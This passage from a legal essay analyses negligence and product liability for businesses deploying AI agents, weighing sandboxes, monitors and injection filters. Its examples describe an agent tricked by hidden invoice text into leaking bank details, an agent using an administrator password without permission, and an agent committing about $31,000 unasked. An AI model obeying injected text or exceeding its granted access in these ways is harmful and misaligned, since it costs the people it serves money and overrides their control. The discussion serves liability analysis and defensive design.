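| Both | $100,000 | 1.5% | $45,000 | $145,000 |

For a company with no sandbox, the monitor is worth buying because it costs $60,000 and prevents $75,000 of expected loss. A court therefore could not tell whether a company was careless to go without a monitor without knowing whether it had a sandbox. A company that had only the monitor might argue that adding a sandbox would cost $40,000 and prevent only $30,000 of expected loss. The suppliers would answer that the company should have bought the sandbox instead of the monitor, because the sandbox is cheaper and more effective.

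Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows these probabilities to within half a percentage point. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a cricket ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. The formula is still useful for judging agent deployments because it counts losses to outsiders, which a company may ignore when deciding what to spend on security.

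### Why common practice is not a complete defense

The wholesaler might reply that hardly any small company sandboxes its agents. Tug owners made a similar argument after two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios.

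In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He also called the tugs unseaworthy, so the case directly links seaworthiness to the modern law of negligence.

Hand's reasoning depended on the radios being cheap, reliable and already on sale. A bank setting that blocks payments to unapproved accounts meets that description today, and so does a separate login with access to only one folder. A court could require both even if most wholesalers used neither. Monitoring for goal drift does not meet the description because researchers have not agreed on how to measure drift. Common practice is still evidence, and it would count against the wholesaler if most of its competitors used sandboxes.

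English law defers more to common practice when the defendant is a professional, such as a doctor. Professionals are usually not negligent if they act as a reasonable body of their profession would, but under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge can reject a practice that has no logical basis.

### The UK taskforce on care and oversight

In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues applied English law to these questions for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Their statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. Whittaker notes that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

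The statement's most specific advice on care concerns professionals. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a professional would likely breach their duty by using an AI system without proper due diligence, particularly if the system is new or its provider is untested, or by failing to oversee the system's output. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". The wholesaler doesn't provide a professional service to its suppliers, so a court would have to extend this advice by analogy. That seems a small step for due diligence, since any careful business would check what a new agent can open before giving it access to other people's bank details.

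Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the inquiry for other defendants will often cover how the company chose the model and whether it should have used AI at all. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict the failure. That would not help the wholesaler much, because hidden text in an invoice is now a well-known attack.

The thief's involvement might excuse the wholesaler, since deployers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by bad actors. However, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes an exception: a company can be liable for misuse that it could and should have prevented. This exception would often apply to prompt injection. The suppliers have a good argument that it applies here, because the wholesaler controlled which folders the agent could read.

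Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. According to A&O Shearman, an application developer is also more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to reduce risks. This could discourage developers from issuing safety updates, but A&O Shearman expects their fear of being sued for not issuing one to outweigh that. The taskforce made the point about developers, so it does not follow that a wholesaler takes on a new duty by installing an update.

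### Missing records and proof of causation

A company can weaken its legal position by keeping poor records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim over a ship worker's hearing loss, the employer had not measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach makes a fact hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence favorably and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests the same approach when a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not. A judge could treat a deployer the same way if it had a duty to keep an execution record and kept none.

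If the records exist, an expert can use them to test what a missing defense would have done. Suppose the expert replays the thief's invoice 100 times to a copy of the agent with a prompt injection filter switched on, and the agent still leaks the file in 30 replays. The filter would probably have prevented the original leak, since it did so in 70% of replays and English civil law requires a probability above 50%. If the agent leaked the file in 60 replays, the suppliers could not win by blaming the missing filter, but they could still win by blaming the missing sandbox, which would have blocked access to the file every time. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore recommends thinking early about how to preserve audit logs and test documents. The parties may also need to ask the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

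English courts sometimes relax the rules on proving causation when scientific evidence cannot show what caused an injury. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers who had breathed asbestos at several jobs could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury, so it is unlikely to help a supplier who has lost only money.

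Under another rule, explained by Mishcon de Reya, a claimant may need to show only that a breach "materially contributed to the damage" when several parties' breaches combine to cause a single harm and no breach was necessary or sufficient by itself. The suppliers may not need this rule. If either a better filter from the developer or a sandbox at the wholesaler would have stopped the leak, each omission meets the ordinary test of causation, and the suppliers can sue both companies.

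The suppliers must take reasonable care too. If the wholesaler had phoned a supplier within an hour of the leak and the supplier had still left its account open for a week, a court could reduce the supplier's damages for contributory negligence.

### Losses that are only financial

A supplier might prove carelessness and causation and still lose, because negligence law protects money much less than it protects people and property. In *Spartan Steel & Alloys Ltd v Martin & Co* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and shut down a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that the power cut had damaged and the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the lost profit on four more batches it had been unable to process, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

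US law has a similar limit. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that there is no general duty to take care against causing purely financial loss. Courts have disagreed about how this limit applies to stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue their employer after thieves stole their personal data from its computers. That year, a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover their costs from a grocery chain whose systems had leaked customers' card numbers.

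The suppliers may therefore have to rely on their contracts with the wholesaler. The traveler whom PocketOS left without a rental car would be in a worse position. The traveler had no contract and suffered no injury or property damage, so would probably lose before the court considered whether leaving the token in an unprotected file was careless.

This limit makes a fitness condition more important for agents that handle money, because their deployers face less threat of a negligence claim and so have less reason to be careful. The condition matters less for an agent that controls a forklift, because anyone it injures can already sue.

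### Proposals to change who has to prove what

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers. An agent would have to get confirmation before any high-risk action, show how certain it is and where its information comes from, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship, which a required confirmation would have prevented.

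A judge could check for these features without being an expert in machine learning. But because the standard is a list, a developer could get credit for a feature that works badly. The standard also does not require resistance to prompt injection. Asking the user to confirm actions makes up for this only if ordinary software decides when to ask. If the model decides, hidden text could cause it to classify emailing a file of bank details as routine and skip the confirmation. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking "approve" and that nobody has compared the framework with the results of real cases.

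Yao would also shift all liability from the user to the developer when an agent adopts a goal nobody gave it. This would be unfair if the deployer had ignored a week of warnings. The rule might not apply to the accounts agent, since an agent that skips delivery notes is still pursuing its assigned goal of paying suppliers. On missing logs, Yao goes further than the taskforce and would allow courts to require whoever controlled the logging to disprove the claim. For the wholesaler's rented agent, that could be the provider.

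*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes the more limited proposal that courts examine an agent's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took reasonable care. This fits easily into existing law because the court would still decide how much weight to give a missing defense.

Ramakrishnan would make it easier for claims against developers to reach a jury. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already allow a similar inference when a product plainly fails. Ramakrishnan argues that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many specialists used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

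How much this doctrine would help depends on what counts as a malfunction. One of Ramakrishnan's definitions covers behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Using an administrator's password without permission might qualify. Accepting a forged invoice as real probably would not, because a clerk who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime or an intentional wrong. His other definition, behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, could include both. Neither definition establishes whether the developer or the deployer was at fault, and in the password example the wholesaler had left the password where the agent could find it.

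Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for catastrophic harm when a developer left out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly caused the harm. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would have met the first condition, since one company did supply radios. Such a rule would encourage developers to copy each other's best defenses, but it could also discourage them from publishing defenses they might later want to drop. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the harm they cause, and he concludes that regulation before release is also necessary.

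### Liability without fault

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI, however careful they had been. Missing defenses would then be irrelevant to many claims. Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers can reduce the risk most cheaply and can include the cost of insurance in their prices. Consumers have little reason to demand safer products, because their health insurers do not charge them more for using dangerous ones.

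Logue rejects this general rule for financial and legal AI because no advisor can control or insure against a falling market. He would still impose strict liability when such a system fails to carry out a task properly. If that rule extended to a wholesaler's payment software, sending money to a thief might count as such a failure, in which case liability would not depend on whether the software had filters.

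Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict (no-fault) liability would make people pay twice for insurance. Someone injured by a robot may already have health insurance. If the manufacturer must also insure against the injury, it will raise its prices, and its customers will pay for both policies. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents, but argues that the benefit could be smaller than the added insurance cost.

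Logue and Geistfeld draw opposite conclusions from the fact that many victims have their own insurance. Settling their disagreement would require figures that nobody yet has, especially the number of injuries that stricter liability would prevent. Geistfeld's objection is weaker for a small supplier with no insurance against theft, because the wholesaler's policy would not duplicate existing coverage.

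### Should compliance protect the deployer?

Obeying every safety rule is normally only evidence that a company was careful. Several US states have gone further to encourage cybersecurity. An Ohio law from 2018 gives a company a defense to certain negligence claims over stolen personal data if its written security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its program. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, but a company can lose the defense if it knew of a threat and did not respond within a reasonable time.

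Other states protect companies only from punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Connecticut did this in 2021, and Texas followed in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The Texas law requires less of businesses with fewer than 20 employees, which can qualify with simple measures such as password rules and staff training.

These laws concern data breaches, so they would not normally apply when an agent pays the wrong account, but they are still useful models. With a safe harbor, a small company knows what to buy and has a reason to buy it before anything goes wrong. But Ohio's one-year grace period is too long for agents, since attackers can copy a new method in days. A complete defense would also protect a wholesaler that followed the required framework but left every supplier's bank details in a folder its agent could read.

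Under a better rule, courts would presume that a deployer took reasonable care if it met the fitness condition and had tested its defenses since the last material change. A victim could rebut the presumption by identifying an inexpensive precaution that the deployer knew or should have known about but didn't take. Courts could also presume carelessness when a deployer breached the condition. The wholesaler without a monitor could then rebut that presumption with the figures from the Hand formula.

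### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A person can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

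When judging whether software is defective, courts must consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that stopped fixing known weaknesses in its agent after selling it could therefore be liable for the resulting injuries.

The Directive also uses rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, failing to meet its cybersecurity requirements could lead to this presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. The same applies if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant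 evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.

The Directive would not help the wholesaler's suppliers, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. It also excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A family could claim if a defective home assistant destroyed its photographs, but PocketOS could not claim for its booking database. Ordinary deployers are not liable under the Directive, though a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer.

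A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some against deployers. The EU has dropped it, so national law still governs those claims. The UK's strict liability rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing those rules.

### Rulings so far

No reported judgment appears to have decided whether a deployer was negligent because its agent lacked a sandbox, a prompt injection defense or monitoring. The taskforce found no English precedent for applying negligence law to AI failures more generally, writing that "it does not appear to have been so applied to date" (quoted in the Law Gazette).

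The closest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not specify what tests or safeguards a careful airline would have used.
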